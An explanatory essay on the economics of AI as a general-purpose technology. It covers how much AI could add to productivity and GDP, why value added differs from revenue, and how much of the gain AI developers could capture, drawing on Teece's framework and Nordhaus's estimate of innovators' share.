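# AI as a general-purpose technology: how much of GDP it could account for, and who would profit

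## What it means to create value, to capture it and to take a share of GDP

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it helps its users invent further things. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) may be joining them, especially generative AI, which produces text, software or images on request and became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. If so, AI could add a great deal to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. But the companies building it would not necessarily grow rich, because the inventors of earlier technologies often kept very little of the gain.

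### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995, the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology by three criteria: it spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps lowering its users' costs, and it makes new products and processes easier to invent. Jovanovic and Rousseau note in *General Purpose Technologies* (2005) that most technologies meet each criterion to some extent, so the label is a matter of degree.

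Jovanovic and Rousseau date electricity's arrival in the United States to 1894, when it supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. Adoption climbed in nearly every industry at once until about 1929. But growth in output per hour fell in the 1890s and recovered only after 1915. Many textile mills had at first just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the old shafts that drove the looms. The productivity gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and power grids reached most of the country.

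AI is spreading, but estimates of how far vary because they measure different things. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses spending records from the payments company Ramp. The US Census Bureau asks a broader sample of firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the bureau's surveys up to early October and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four.

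Firms can use AI without yet benefiting from it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives had seen no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The gains may be delayed, as they were with electricity, and a survey of electrified mills in 1900 might have found roughly the same thing. But AI may also be less useful than people hope, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations.

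The case for continued improvement is much stronger. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this rate of decline at 54 times that of electricity in the century up to 1973. In one unusually steep case, the cost of answering a PhD-level science question at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

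Whether AI leads its users to invent things is harder to judge. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, point to programming assistants, agents that carry out whole tasks such as filing insurance claims, and software that connects models to robots. They call the evidence that generative AI is general-purpose "suggestive", and an OECD study, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?*, comes to a similar view. But most of the inventions they cite come from software companies, and Baily and colleagues leave open whether other firms will reorganise their work around AI, as factories had to do around the electric motor. They note that the surge in productivity from computers came some fifty years after the main inventions. Bresnahan (2024), in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?*, described the early commercial uses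 of AI as narrow but extremely profitable, and thought the technology would need further innovations to become general.

### The layers of the AI industry

AI reaches its users through a chain of sellers.

- **Chip makers** design and manufacture the processors that train and run AI models. Nvidia is the best known.
- **Data-centre owners** house those chips, power and cool them, and rent out compute, meaning computing capacity. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and a few others own most of the data centres.
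- **Model developers**, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use compute to train large models and then to run them for customers, which the industry calls inference. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, so that many firms can sell access to the same model.
- **Application companies** turn models into products for particular jobs, such as drafting contracts or handling medical paperwork. Most rent the model from a developer.
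- **Users** are the businesses and households at the end of the chain.

Other papers divide the industry somewhat differently. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Who Profits the Most From Generative AI?* treats data as a separate layer, and Lorente's *Value Creation and Value Capture in AI* (2025) rejects the chain as too simple. In practice, one company can operate in several layers, as Google does by designing chips, owning data centres, training models and selling applications.

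### Benefit, revenue, value added and profit

People confuse four quantities when they discuss what AI is "worth". The benefit to users is the most they would have paid for the service. Revenue is what they do pay. For a household, the difference between the two is consumer surplus. Value added is a firm's sales minus the cost of what it bought from other firms to produce what it sold. Profit is what remains of value added after the firm has paid its workers, lenders and taxes and allowed for wear on its equipment, so a firm can have high revenue and substantial value added but no profit.

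GDP is the sum of value added, so AI's share of it cannot be found by adding up revenues. Suppose a customer pays an application company $60. The application company pays a model developer $40, the developer pays a data-centre owner $30, and the data-centre owner pays $5 for electricity.

| Firm | Revenue | Bought from other firms | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $60 | $40 | $20 |
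| Model developer | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Data-centre owner | $30 | $5 | $25 |
| Electricity supplier | $5 | $0 | $5 |
| Total | $135 | | $60 |

The four firms' revenues total $135, but the customer paid only $60, which is the total value the firms added. Adding up real companies' revenues also counts some money more than once. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Whatever part of that went to cloud companies also appears in their sales.

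*Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (Teece, 2018) reproduces a consultancy's estimate that the mobile industry had revenues of $3.26 trillion in 2014. The total includes $260 billion for makers of components, $450 billion for makers of devices and $520 billion for shops that sold devices. A shop's revenue from a phone includes what it paid the manufacturer, which in turn includes the price of the screen. The total therefore counts the screen three times, which makes it a poor guide to the industry's share of GDP.

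Chips last for years, so a data-centre owner's purchase of them is capital spending. National accounts subtract electricity from the owner's value added, but not chips, which they count as investment straight away. The owner spreads the cost of the chips against its profits over the years it uses them. A building boom can therefore raise GDP long before the data centres have earned anything, though imported equipment doesn't add to GDP.

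A technology can also transform an economy and remain a small part of GDP, because GDP values things at the price people pay for them. When AI becomes 13 times cheaper, total spending on it falls unless people buy at least 13 times as much. The gain appears instead in the output of law firms, hospitals and factories that get more done. AI's contribution to GDP can therefore be many times the AI industry's share of GDP. Economic historians have long measured this kind of contribution separately. Teece cites an estimate that railways saved Britain between 7% and 11% of its national income in 1865, which counts the gain to railway users rather than the railway companies' earnings.

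GDP leaves out some of the benefit. Statisticians adjust for falling prices, so cheaper goods do show up as growth in real output. But if a household would pay $20 a month for a chatbot it uses for free, nearly all of that $20 is consumer surplus, which GDP doesn't count.

### Dividing a saving of $100

If an AI service saves a business $100 of labour on a task and costs $10 to run, there is $90 to share out, and competition determines who gets it.

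If only one company sells the service, it can charge nearly the whole $100, but it has to leave the business some reason to switch. At a price of $90, for example, the seller keeps $80 and the business keeps $10. If several companies sell equally good services, they will undercut each other as long as the price is above the running cost. The price might end up at $12, which leaves $2 for the seller and $88 for the business.

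The business may not keep its $88 for long. Its rivals can buy the same service and then cut their prices to win customers. If they compete hard, the saving passes to consumers.

| Situation | Price of the service | Seller keeps | Business keeps | Consumers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | $90 | $80 | $10 | $0 |
| Several sellers | $12 | $2 | $88 | $0 |
| Several sellers, and the business's rivals adopt too | $12 | $2 | about $0 | about $88 |

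The AI does the same work in every row, but the revenue from it is $90 in one row and $12 in the others, so low revenue doesn't prove that a technology is useless. The seller's value capture is the share it keeps as profit.

The $10 covers only the cost of running the model. Suppose training it cost $1 billion. At a margin of $80 per use, the developer recovers this after 12.5 million uses, but at a margin of $2 it needs 500 million. Competition that benefits users can therefore leave developers unable to pay for the next model.

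The economy's overall gain depends on what happens to the worker whose labour the business no longer buys. If the worker moves to another job that produces $100 of something else, the economy is $90 better off. If the worker finds no other work, the $90 that sellers, businesses and consumers share comes out of $100 of lost wages. The economy then has the same product as before, but has used up $10 of chips and electricity to make it.

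### Who profits from an innovation

Whether the price settles near $90 or near $12 depends on what keeps a second seller out. The economist David Teece gave the standard account in a 1986 paper. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of that paper, starts with firms that invented something valuable and then lost the market for it. The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body, to the United States in 1973. It lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown was the first company to sell cola in a can and the first to sell a diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi copied both almost immediately. IBM, by contrast, did very well with a personal computer that contained nothing advanced.

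Teece explains such outcomes largely by two conditions. One is how easily others can imitate the innovation, which determines its appropriability, the fraction of the benefit that the innovator can keep. Patents protect new chemicals and simple mechanical inventions fairly well, but rivals can often design around a patent at modest cost. Secrecy protects some products, such as the syrup in Coca-Cola. Know-how that people can pass on only by demonstration is also hard to copy. A published mathematical method has almost no protection.

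The other condition is who owns the complementary assets, the things besides the innovation that a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories, distribution, repair shops and a trusted brand. Some of these are generic. A plant that makes running shoes can make almost any running shoe, so its owner can't demand much from the inventor of a new one. Others are specialised, like the repair shops Mazda needed for its unusual rotary engine.

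If imitation is hard, the innovator has time to build the assets it lacks, or can license the invention and let others build them. If imitation is easy and the necessary assets are specialised, the profit goes to whoever owns the assets. If imitation is easy and the assets are generic, nobody has anything scarce to sell and customers keep most of the gain. In the $100 example, suppose several developers offer equally good models but all depend on one supplier of chips. That supplier can raise its prices, and with them the $10 running cost, until it takes most of the $90. Economists call such income economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use.

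The first firm to market can lose out to an imitator. While an industry is still working out what its product should look like, Teece argues, an imitator can improve on the pioneer's design, and its version can become the standard. De Havilland's Comet jet airliner entered service years before Boeing's 707, but its design was flawed. Once buyers have settled on a design, firms compete on price and scale, which favours those that already own factories and distribution.

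General-purpose technologies are especially hard to profit from. Teece wrote in 2018 that their pioneers "can typically extract only a tiny fraction of the value". One reason he gave is that no firm owns the complementary assets for every industry that will use the technology. Buyers know this, so the inventor can't credibly threaten to do without them. The glassmaker Pilkington had strong patents on the float glass process, which had cut production costs by about 75% by 1974. But it couldn't build plants all over the world itself, so it licensed the process for 6% of revenues. William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators also kept only a small share of the gains from their work, about 2.2%.

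Teece also mentions that sellers struggle to charge each customer a different price, so even a monopolist fails to capture some of the value it creates. Suppose ten businesses save $100 each from the AI service and an eleventh saves $500. At a single price of $90, the seller makes a profit of $80 from each business, or $880 in total. At $490, it would sell only to the eleventh and make $480. It therefore charges $90, and the eleventh business keeps $410 of its savings.

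How AI fits this account is still in dispute. In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's two conditions to model developers. They found that patents gave weak protection. Google researchers had openly published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. Secrecy about trained models and engineers' practical knowledge gave better protection, although engineers could take that knowledge to a new employer. Azoulay and colleagues put more weight on complementary assets, including compute, private training data, and the information a developer gathers from its own users. They expected a few large companies to control these assets and confine newcomers to applications. A leaked Google memo of May 2023 had predicted the opposite, on the grounds that outsiders could adapt open models ever more cheaply. Both predictions could be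 partly right, since open releases may make models plentiful while chips remain scarce.

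## How much AI could add to output, and how much would be spent on it

The gains to be divided depend on how much AI raises output. Estimates of that increase over the coming decade range from under 1% to about 20%, and most use the same short formula with different inputs. The AI industry's own sales are a separate quantity, and could grow or shrink as AI gets cheaper.

### Counting the tasks that AI makes cheaper

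Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, set out the formula in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It rests on Hulten's theorem, which weights each saving by the size of the activity it affects. If a task makes up 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce about 0.2% more with the same workers and equipment. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity, meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined. For AI, the sum is:

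productivity gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those that firms can profitably automate × average cost saving

Acemoglu started with a study that rated job tasks by whether a language model could greatly speed them up. Weighted by wages, the tasks that it could made up about 20% of the economy. A study of computer vision suggested that firms could profitably automate 23% of such tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. In two experiments, on customer service and professional writing, AI cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up only a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving was about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. Acemoglu then cut this to a little over 0.5%, because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and he expected AI to save less on hard ones.

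The 27% has held up reasonably well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts typical gains at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The 23% looks much weaker, because it was estimated for a different kind of AI and depends on the cost of AI, which has fallen steeply since. If firms could profitably automate every task in Acemoglu's 20%, his formula would give 3%.

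### What the larger estimates change

Goldman Sachs made the best-known early forecast, predicting in 2023 that generative AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. It assumed AI could take over about a quarter of current work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%.

In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD later adapted Acemoglu's method industry by industry. They used a saving of 30%, close to his 27%, but applied it to the cost of equipment and offices as well as labour, on the grounds that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the desk and the computer. That change alone roughly doubles the result. They also replaced his 23% with a forecast of the share of firms that would use AI in their core business by 2034. For the United States and Britain, the forecast ranged from 30%, if AI spreads as slowly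 as electricity did, to about 60%, if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

Filippucci and colleagues judged that AI could speed up between 50% and 80% of tasks in knowledge-intensive services such as finance and software. The gain in such an industry over ten years would be between 4.5% (30% × 50% × 30%) and about 14% (30% × 80% × 60%). These services make up about a quarter of the American economy, compared with about 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. They projected that AI would add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to growth in labour productivity (output per worker or per hour) across the American and British economies.

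Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, extended the calculation to the OECD and G20 countries and found gains in real income per person of 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year. A country that adopts AI slowly still gets cheaper imports from faster adopters, but its exporters lose business to those competitors.

The consultancy Oxford Economics is more cautious and expects generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5% more productive over the next decade.

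*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives the largest estimate, about 20%. It extrapolates from experiments in which consultants, analysts and managers worked with successively better models to an average productivity gain of 175% per task over the decade. Someone who produces 175% more in an hour produces 2.75 times as much, so each piece of work takes 64% less labour. The two percentages are nearly equal for small gains but differ widely for one this large. Even with the 175%, Acemoglu's other inputs would give only about 4.5%. To reach 20%, firms would also have to automate practically all of the 20% of tasks he counts. If they did, and the labour saving was 64%, the gain would be about 7%.

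| Estimate | What it measures | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Total factor productivity, United States | 0.7% |
| Oxford Economics | Productivity, United States | 3.5% |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | GDP, world | 7% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, G7 study | Labour productivity, United States and Britain | 4–14% |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | Productivity | 20% |

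The rows measure slightly different things. Labour productivity usually rises more than total factor productivity, because firms also give each worker more equipment. Still, the estimates differ mainly on how much work AI will do, and much less on how much it will save on each task.

The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula counts savings on existing tasks but ignores AI's effect on research, where even a mild change might double the rate of productivity growth. The objection is serious because faster invention raises output every year, while making an existing task cheaper raises it only once. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a study by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think that AI tools are already speeding up research and development, and cite work on proteins and on AI itself. The estimates also leave out the possibility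 of an economy in which AI can do nearly all work, where growth could be much faster.

Hulten's theorem is also exact only for small changes. For large ones, the result depends on how people respond to the new prices. If they buy much more of what AI makes cheaper, the gain grows. If they don't, they spend an increasing share of their money on things that AI has barely improved, such as construction or personal care, which hold back the average. Economists call this the Baumol effect. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) modelled it for 65 American industries and found gains of up to 0.9 percentage points a year in total factor productivity. The effect was small as long as buyers switched readily between industries' products, or workers and capital could move freely.

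### Spending on data centres is not a productivity gain

AI has already raised American GDP, mostly because companies are spending heavily on building it. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. Furman assumed that 75% of this went on imports, which add nothing to American GDP, and found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Share prices also rose, and households spend more when they feel richer. Furman estimated that the building boom and this extra household spending together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

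Furman deliberately left out any productivity gains, which he thinks are beginning but are "debatable and not large". His 0.6% can't be compared with the forecasts in the table, because it measures extra demand, while they measure an increase in what the economy can produce. The extra demand lasts only as long as the spending. In Furman's simulation, an end to the boom and to the gains in AI shares would take about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

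The American economy was also near full employment when the boom began, so some of the workers and materials came from other parts of the economy. Private investment other than in computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, reports that demand from AI companies has raised the cost of inputs and, in turn, the price of consumer electronics. Carollo and colleagues found the effect large enough to raise overall inflation, whereas a productivity gain would normally lower prices. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that spending on the buildout will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, but even that would be little evidence of how useful the data centres will turn out to be.

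### What the productivity figures show

American labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, calculates that ten years at the faster rate would leave GDP per person 7% higher than ten years at the slower one. That matches Goldman's forecast, so if AI caused the whole increase in productivity growth, it would already be raising output as fast as the optimists predict.

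AI probably isn't the cause of the acceleration in productivity growth. The acceleration began before ChatGPT came out, when AI investment was still small, and Syverson suggests another possible cause, the burst of new businesses and job changes during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues also attribute the acceleration mostly to events before generative AI spread. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that a few industries produced most of the gains and that differences in AI adoption explained little of them.

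Syverson also found that industries that had adopted more AI by 2025 contributed more to the acceleration, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. Retail is the main exception, since its productivity jumped although it used little AI. Excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, but Syverson admits that dropping an industry that doesn't fit the pattern puts him "on thin statistical ice".

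Workers' own reports are more encouraging. The World Economic Forum (2026) cites St. Louis Fed research in which workers reported that generative AI saved them time equal to 1.6% of all working hours. If they used that time productively, labour productivity would rise by about 1.3%, which is already more than Acemoglu expected in ten years, although his estimate was for total factor productivity. That is a big assumption, because a worker who finishes a report an hour early may have an easier afternoon instead of starting another report, and the easier afternoon adds nothing to output. This may be one reason why most executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity. *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that American executives nonetheless expect an average productivity gain of 2.25% over three years.

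Some economists think AI's productivity gains already show up in the national figures. Imas switched to this view in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, after statisticians revised productivity sharply upwards. The chief economist of the International Monetary Fund was still unpersuaded a month later, according to Lokmat Times' *AI boom yet to lift global productivity* (2026). The national figures will probably not settle the disagreement soon, because they can't separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed after 2020.

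### Why the gains may come late

The slow adoption of electricity in factories gives some reason to be patient with AI. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why factories took so long to give each machine its own motor. The change brought the largest gains in a lighter, single-storey building, with the machines arranged in the order of the work. This required a new factory, and the old ones still worked well. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) repeats David's finding that the change did not really gather pace until after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first power stations.

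Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a measurement effect they called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm has 100 workers and produces $100 of goods an hour, then assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI for a year. Output falls to $90 an hour, and since the firm still pays 100 workers, its measured productivity falls by 10%. Yet the ten workers have produced a better way of working, which is valuable. Statisticians don't count it as investment, though they would if the workers had put up an office building.

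Later the error reverses. If the reorganised firm produces $115 an hour with the same 100 workers, measured productivity rises 28% from its low point. Part of this rise is a return on the earlier redesign, but statisticians attribute all of it to productivity because they never recorded the redesign as capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips below true productivity and then rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J. Syverson writes that for earlier technologies the dip may have lasted well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%.

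Brynjolfsson and Syverson differ on where AI is on the curve. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported that Brynjolfsson believes the "harvest phase" has begun. Syverson thinks it is too early to tell.

The J-curve is plausible but hard to use as evidence, because a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its early years. One way to test it is to look for the hidden investment, and so far there isn't much at the typical firm. More than half of the businesses in the Atlanta Fed survey expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026. This may not count the time staff spend reorganising, but it suggests that most firms have barely started. If so, a large dip can't yet explain their slow progress, and most of the reorganisation and its effects are still to come.

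### What share of spending AI could take

Businesses and households might gain a great deal from AI while spending little on it. The Atlanta Fed estimates that private American firms will invest about $280 billion in AI in 2026, or roughly 0.8% of GDP. A few very large investors account for much of that, so ordinary customers spend less than the total suggests.

Whether the share rises as AI gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily buyers replace other inputs with AI when its relative price falls. In the standard model, the quantity of AI that people buy, relative to everything else, varies as its relative price to the power −σ. Spending is price times quantity, so relative spending varies as:

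(relative price)^(1−σ)

Suppose that people spend $1 on AI for every $99 they spend on other things, and the price of AI falls to a tenth.

| σ | Quantity of AI, relative to other inputs | Spending on AI, relative to other inputs | AI's share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | about a third | 0.3% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged | 1% |
| 2 | 100 times as much | 10 times as much | 9% |

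People use more AI in every row, but at σ = 0.5 the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price. A second tenfold fall in price would cut AI's share to 0.1% in the first row and raise it to 50% in the last. Small differences in σ therefore have a large effect on AI's share when prices fall as fast as they have for AI.

A technology can become indispensable while its share of income shrinks, as lighting did. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in 2006 that the price of light in Britain fell about 3,000-fold between 1800 and 2000, while use per person rose about 6,500-fold. Spending per person on light therefore roughly doubled, but incomes rose 15-fold, so lighting's share of income fell to about a seventh of its 1800 level. In the formula, that corresponds to a σ of about 0.75. Farming's share of American employment also shrank, from about 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, because people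 who can afford more food don't eat very much more of it.

Computing is probably a better comparison for AI than light or food, because light and food each meet a limited need, while AI may be able to do many kinds of work. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) collects studies of the price elasticity of demand for cloud services, which is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. For something that takes up a small part of total spending, this is almost the same as σ. Customers of Amazon's early cloud service had an elasticity of 1.2 in 2013, so a tenfold fall in price would have raised their spending by about 60%. Later studies found elasticities of 0.63 to 0.94 for most groups of services, and about 0.5 in one case, which means that spending falls when the price does. The first customers may have been unusually quick to find new uses, but the studies differ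 too much to establish a trend.

There is little evidence on AI itself. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of text developers charge for), found that models with a 10% lower price were used only 0.5–0.7% more. That would put the price elasticity below 0.1, but the comparison is misleading because the expensive models are usually better and people use them for that reason.

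Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, got around this by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. They found an elasticity of about 1.1. Even this is too high for AI as a whole, since a customer who switches to a cheaper seller adds to that seller's business without using more AI. They concluded that price cuts don't raise total spending in the short run but might do so in the long run, because firms take time to decide where to use AI.

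Total spending has grown quickly. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on direct access to models rose from $3.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $8.4 billion by the middle of the year. If prices fell 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, they would have dropped by a factor of 3.6 over those six months. If that alone had caused the growth in spending, σ would be about 1.7. But more firms also began using AI, and better models could do work that earlier ones couldn't do at any price.

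Customers have also used lower prices to buy better AI. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, became about 1,000 times cheaper within two years, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because they switched to stronger models. Customers also gave the models bigger jobs. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the average request from a coding agent, a program that writes software largely by itself, grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. The paper could not establish how much of this growth was due to lower prices.

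The short-run estimates suggest that if AI had a fixed set of uses, its share of spending would stay about level or fall as it got cheaper, as happened with light. For the share to grow much beyond 1%, AI would have to keep taking on new kinds of work faster than the old kinds get cheaper. So far it has, but the record for AI covers only three or four years, compared with two centuries for lighting.

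## What American innovators kept of the gains from innovation, 1948 to 2001

The best-known estimate is that American innovators kept 2.2% of the gains from their work between 1948 and 2001. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) derives this figure by comparing productivity with profits. It depends on how much of a saving innovators keep at first and how quickly they lose it, and both could be quite different for AI.

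### A model of an innovator's profit

Nordhaus wanted to measure what he called Schumpeterian profits, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. These are the profits from innovation above the normal return on an investment of similar risk.

Suppose a product costs C0 to make and competition keeps its price at C0. An innovation then lowers the cost to C1, and the innovator charges:

P1 = C1 + α(C0 − C1)

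Here α (alpha) is the share of the cost saving that the innovator keeps at first. If the cost falls from $100 to $90 and α is 7%, the price falls to $90.70. The innovator keeps 70 cents on each unit and the buyer saves $9.30.

The innovator's advantage then erodes as patents expire, rivals copy the innovation or work around it, and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it erodes at a constant rate of λ (lambda) a year, so that after t years the innovator keeps αe^(−λt) of the saving and buyers get the rest. If λ is 20%, the innovator's 70 cents shrinks to 57 cents after one year, 26 cents after five and 9 cents after ten.

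Most industries innovate repeatedly, so their profit at any moment is what remains of the advantages from all their past innovations. Suppose that costs fall at a steady rate of h a year, which is also the growth rate of productivity. If the cost today is C, then t years ago it was Ce^(ht), and it was falling by hCe^(ht) a year. The industry still keeps αe^(−λt) of each of those savings. Adding them up over all past years and dividing by C gives the steady profit margin, as a fraction of cost:

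μ* = αh / (λ − h)

The margin is higher if innovators keep more of each saving, innovate faster or lose their advantage more slowly. The formula holds only if λ is greater than h, since otherwise old advantages would accumulate faster than they eroded.

In Nordhaus's example, α is 0.2, productivity grows by 1.8% a year and the advantage erodes by 8% a year. This gives a margin of 0.2 × 0.018 / (0.08 − 0.018), or 5.8%. He also simulated an industry in which innovations arrive irregularly. Its margin averaged 4.3%, jumping after each big invention and shrinking in the quiet years that followed.

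### From profit margins to 2.2%

To estimate α, Nordhaus used official figures for American private business, excluding farming because land makes up so much of its capital. He measured the profit margin as all property income divided by total costs. Most of that income is an ordinary return on buildings and machines, so the size of the margin is a poor measure of profits from innovation. He looked instead at whether the margin was higher when productivity grew faster.

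In one of his regressions, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a margin 0.39 percentage points higher. When h is small, the margin is approximately αh/λ, so α is roughly 0.39 × λ.

To calculate α from this, Nordhaus needed λ, the rate of erosion, but he couldn't estimate both from his data. When he tried to estimate λ from changes in the margin over time, he got negative rates, which would mean that an innovator's advantage grows by itself. He therefore assumed a λ of 20%, which fits the records of how long firms keep renewing their patents. That makes α 7.8% in this regression. He ran eight versions, some with annual figures and others with ten-year averages, found values of α between 5.9% and 10.4%, and settled on about 7%.

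By these estimates, Schumpeterian profits were only 0.4–0.7% of output and 3.8% of all corporate profits, and they added 0.19 percentage points a year to the return on capital.

The 7% is what innovators keep in the first year. Their share of the whole gain is smaller, because the saving continues after their advantage has gone. Suppose an innovation saves $100 million a year forever. If we discount future money by 9% a year, the whole saving is worth $100 million / 0.09 today, or about $1.1 billion. The innovator's part starts at $7 million a year and erodes by 20% a year, so it is worth $7 million / (0.20 + 0.09), or about $24 million. That is 2.2% of the total. With a discount rate of r, the general formula is:

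innovator's share of the total gain = αr / (λ + r)

Nordhaus did not print a formula for this last step, but he wrote that he had used a discount rate of 10% and economic growth of 3% a year. With a 10% discount rate, the formula used here gives 2.3%, or 1.8% if the annual saving also grows by 3% a year. Nordhaus's own results ranged from 1.3% to 3.3% across all his estimates of α and λ. "About 2%" is therefore safer than 2.2%.

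### What the formula implies for AI

The same formula gives very different answers if AI developers keep more of the gains at first or hold their lead for longer. The table uses a discount rate of 9%, and its figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

| Share of the saving kept at first (α) | Lead erodes 5% a year | Lead erodes 20% a year | Lead erodes 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 4.5% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
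| 50% | 32.1% | 15.5% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 64.3% | 31.0% | 15.3% |

Even a developer that kept the entire saving at first would get less than a third of the total gain if its lead shrank as quickly as Nordhaus assumed.

If AI permanently made a $30 trillion economy 3.5% more productive, as Oxford Economics expects for the United States, the gain would be about $1 trillion a year, with a present value of nearly $12 trillion. With Nordhaus's values, the innovators' profits above a normal return would have a present value of about $250 billion. If innovators initially kept half of each saving, those profits would be worth about $1.8 trillion, and everyone else would still get most of the gain.

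There is disagreement about which values suit AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue in *Three theses on AI value capture* that model developers will keep little of the gains, because businesses can switch models by changing a setting and open-weight models limit what developers can charge. They note that the most widely used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens in the first half of 2026, compared with $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But these prices show that many customers would pay about 22 times as much for a better model, so open-weight models did not limit prices very tightly. Garicano and Saa-Requejo also accept that a developer could keep its lead if its models improved with use, as Google's search engine did, and they think this could happen in programming.

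### How far to trust the estimate

The 2.2% counts only profit above a normal return, so it leaves out much of what innovating firms earn. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) gives a rough idea of how large this omission is. The United States spends about 2.7% of GDP on research and development (R&D), and income per person grows by about 1.8% a year. If the research causes all of that growth, and future gains are discounted by 5% a year, then $1 of R&D produces benefits worth $13.30. Firms that earned only a normal return on their research would get back $1 of the $13.30, or 7.5%, and Nordhaus would count none of that $1. At a discount rate of 10%, the benefits are worth $6.70 and the firms' share is 15%.

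New technology also requires new equipment. When Jones and Summers counted all of that investment as well, their estimate of the benefit fell to $4 for each $1 spent. If investors earned only a normal return, they would receive a quarter of the benefit, but those investors would include every firm that bought the equipment as well as the innovators. Similarly, the owner of a data centre could earn 10% a year on billions of dollars without making any Schumpeterian profit. High salaries for AI researchers wouldn't count as Schumpeterian profit either, because they are a cost to the firm.

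The 2.2% is also an average over very different industries. Nordhaus notes that drug makers seem to capture a substantial part of the value of new medicines. Farm productivity grew rapidly, but this didn't make farmers or farm equipment makers especially profitable. His data leave out farms but include the benefits of improvements that nobody could own, such as better weather forecasts. A firm with a well-protected invention should therefore expect to keep more than the average.

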